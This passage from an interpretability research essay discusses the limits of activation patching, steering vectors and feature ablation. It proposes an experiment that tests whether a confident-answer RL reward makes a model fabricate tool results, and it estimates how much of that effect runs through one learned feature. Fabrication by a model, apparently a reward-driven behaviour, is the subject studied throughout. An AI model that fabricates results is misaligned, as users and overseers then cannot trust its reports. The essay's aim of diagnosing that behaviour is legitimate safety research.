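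The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on such neurons, but only when the team prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. The risk therefore seems greatest when researchers choose a direction by searching for the desired effect. It is lower for a feature chosen because it differs between checkpoints, though researchers who steer with a thousand features and keep the best ten are also selecting by effect.

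Liu and Chen test an intervention by repeating it while holding later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs that end in the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on an unnatural pathway. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. Checking whether the edited activation itself looked natural did worse than guessing on the pronoun task. In the warehouse experiment, the starting checkpoint already fabricates in 15% of cases, and those runs would supply the natural ranges for testing the added feature.

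Patching can also produce too large an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied cases in which copying a learned part of an activation changed the output more than copying the whole activation. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, patching one learned direction just before the output shifted the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to produce a larger effect.

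To interpret a feature's share of the rise in fabrication, researchers can also replace the tuned model's whole activation at the chosen layer with the starting checkpoint's. Suppose this lowers fabrication only from 60% to 50%, a drop of 10 points, while removing the candidate feature alone lowers it by 18 points. Other changes at the layer would then probably be reducing fabrication, and reporting that the feature accounts for 40% of the rise without mentioning them would be misleading.

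Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot show which steering vector a model uses. If later layers ignore some direction, researchers can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output, at least for small interventions, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. In their experiments, adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness made little difference. But each added vector had a length of 1 and would barely have turned a much longer steering vector, so the mathematical argument is more convincing than this test. The argument weakens the claim that the model represents fabrication in exactly the direction of a removed feature, although the effect of removing that feature is still real.

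Steering effects can still be specific. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors at 109 settings with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts equally. The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on its scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. Disturbing the model therefore does not explain the effect alone, though according to the paper the direction need not be unique.

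Random controls are not always enough, however, to show that an effect is specific to one vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a chosen task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the chosen task's vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the chosen task's vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three vectors with a meaningful structure had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. With only the random control, the Qwen effect would have looked specific to the chosen task's vector. The warehouse experiment should therefore also remove features for related things, such as numbers, confident wording and the format of tool results.

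### The training cause and the internal route

If the four training conditions differ only in their rewards, and the difference in fabrication holds across seeds, the difference in rewards caused it. This conclusion does not require a crosscoder, correct feature labels or any knowledge of how the model works. It applies only to this starting checkpoint and these tasks, because results might differ with a larger model or a different mix of tools.

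An ablation can show that some of a finished model's fabrication depends on a feature, but not why training produced that feature. Supervised training on confident answers might produce the same feature, and a model from a second run with the same reward might fabricate as often without relying on it. Shi and colleagues' matched SFT and RL runs are a good basis for comparing the two methods, but ablating features in the finished RL models could not show which part of the RL procedure had strengthened those features.

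OpenAI's two o3-mini runs with weak and strict graders are the existing experiments closest to this design. They are fairly good evidence of a cause in training, but the search for a responsible feature used GPT-4o, so the evidence for the cause and the evidence for the suggested internal mechanism come from different models.

The proposed experiment could connect the two by removing the candidate feature from models in both the confident and neutral conditions. Suppose the rate falls from 60% to 42% in the confident condition and from 22% to 20% in the neutral one. The gap due to the reward then shrinks by 16 points, from 38 to 22, so about 42% of the reward's effect passes through the feature. This is a better estimate of that share than the original 40%, because the rise from 15% to 60% also included the effect of ordinary RL.

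Researchers could then repeat the training with the confident reward while keeping the feature inactive throughout. If the fabrication rate stayed near 22%, the model would have needed the feature to learn the behaviour. If it still reached 60%, the reward would have produced the behaviour without the feature, and developers would have to change the reward to prevent it.
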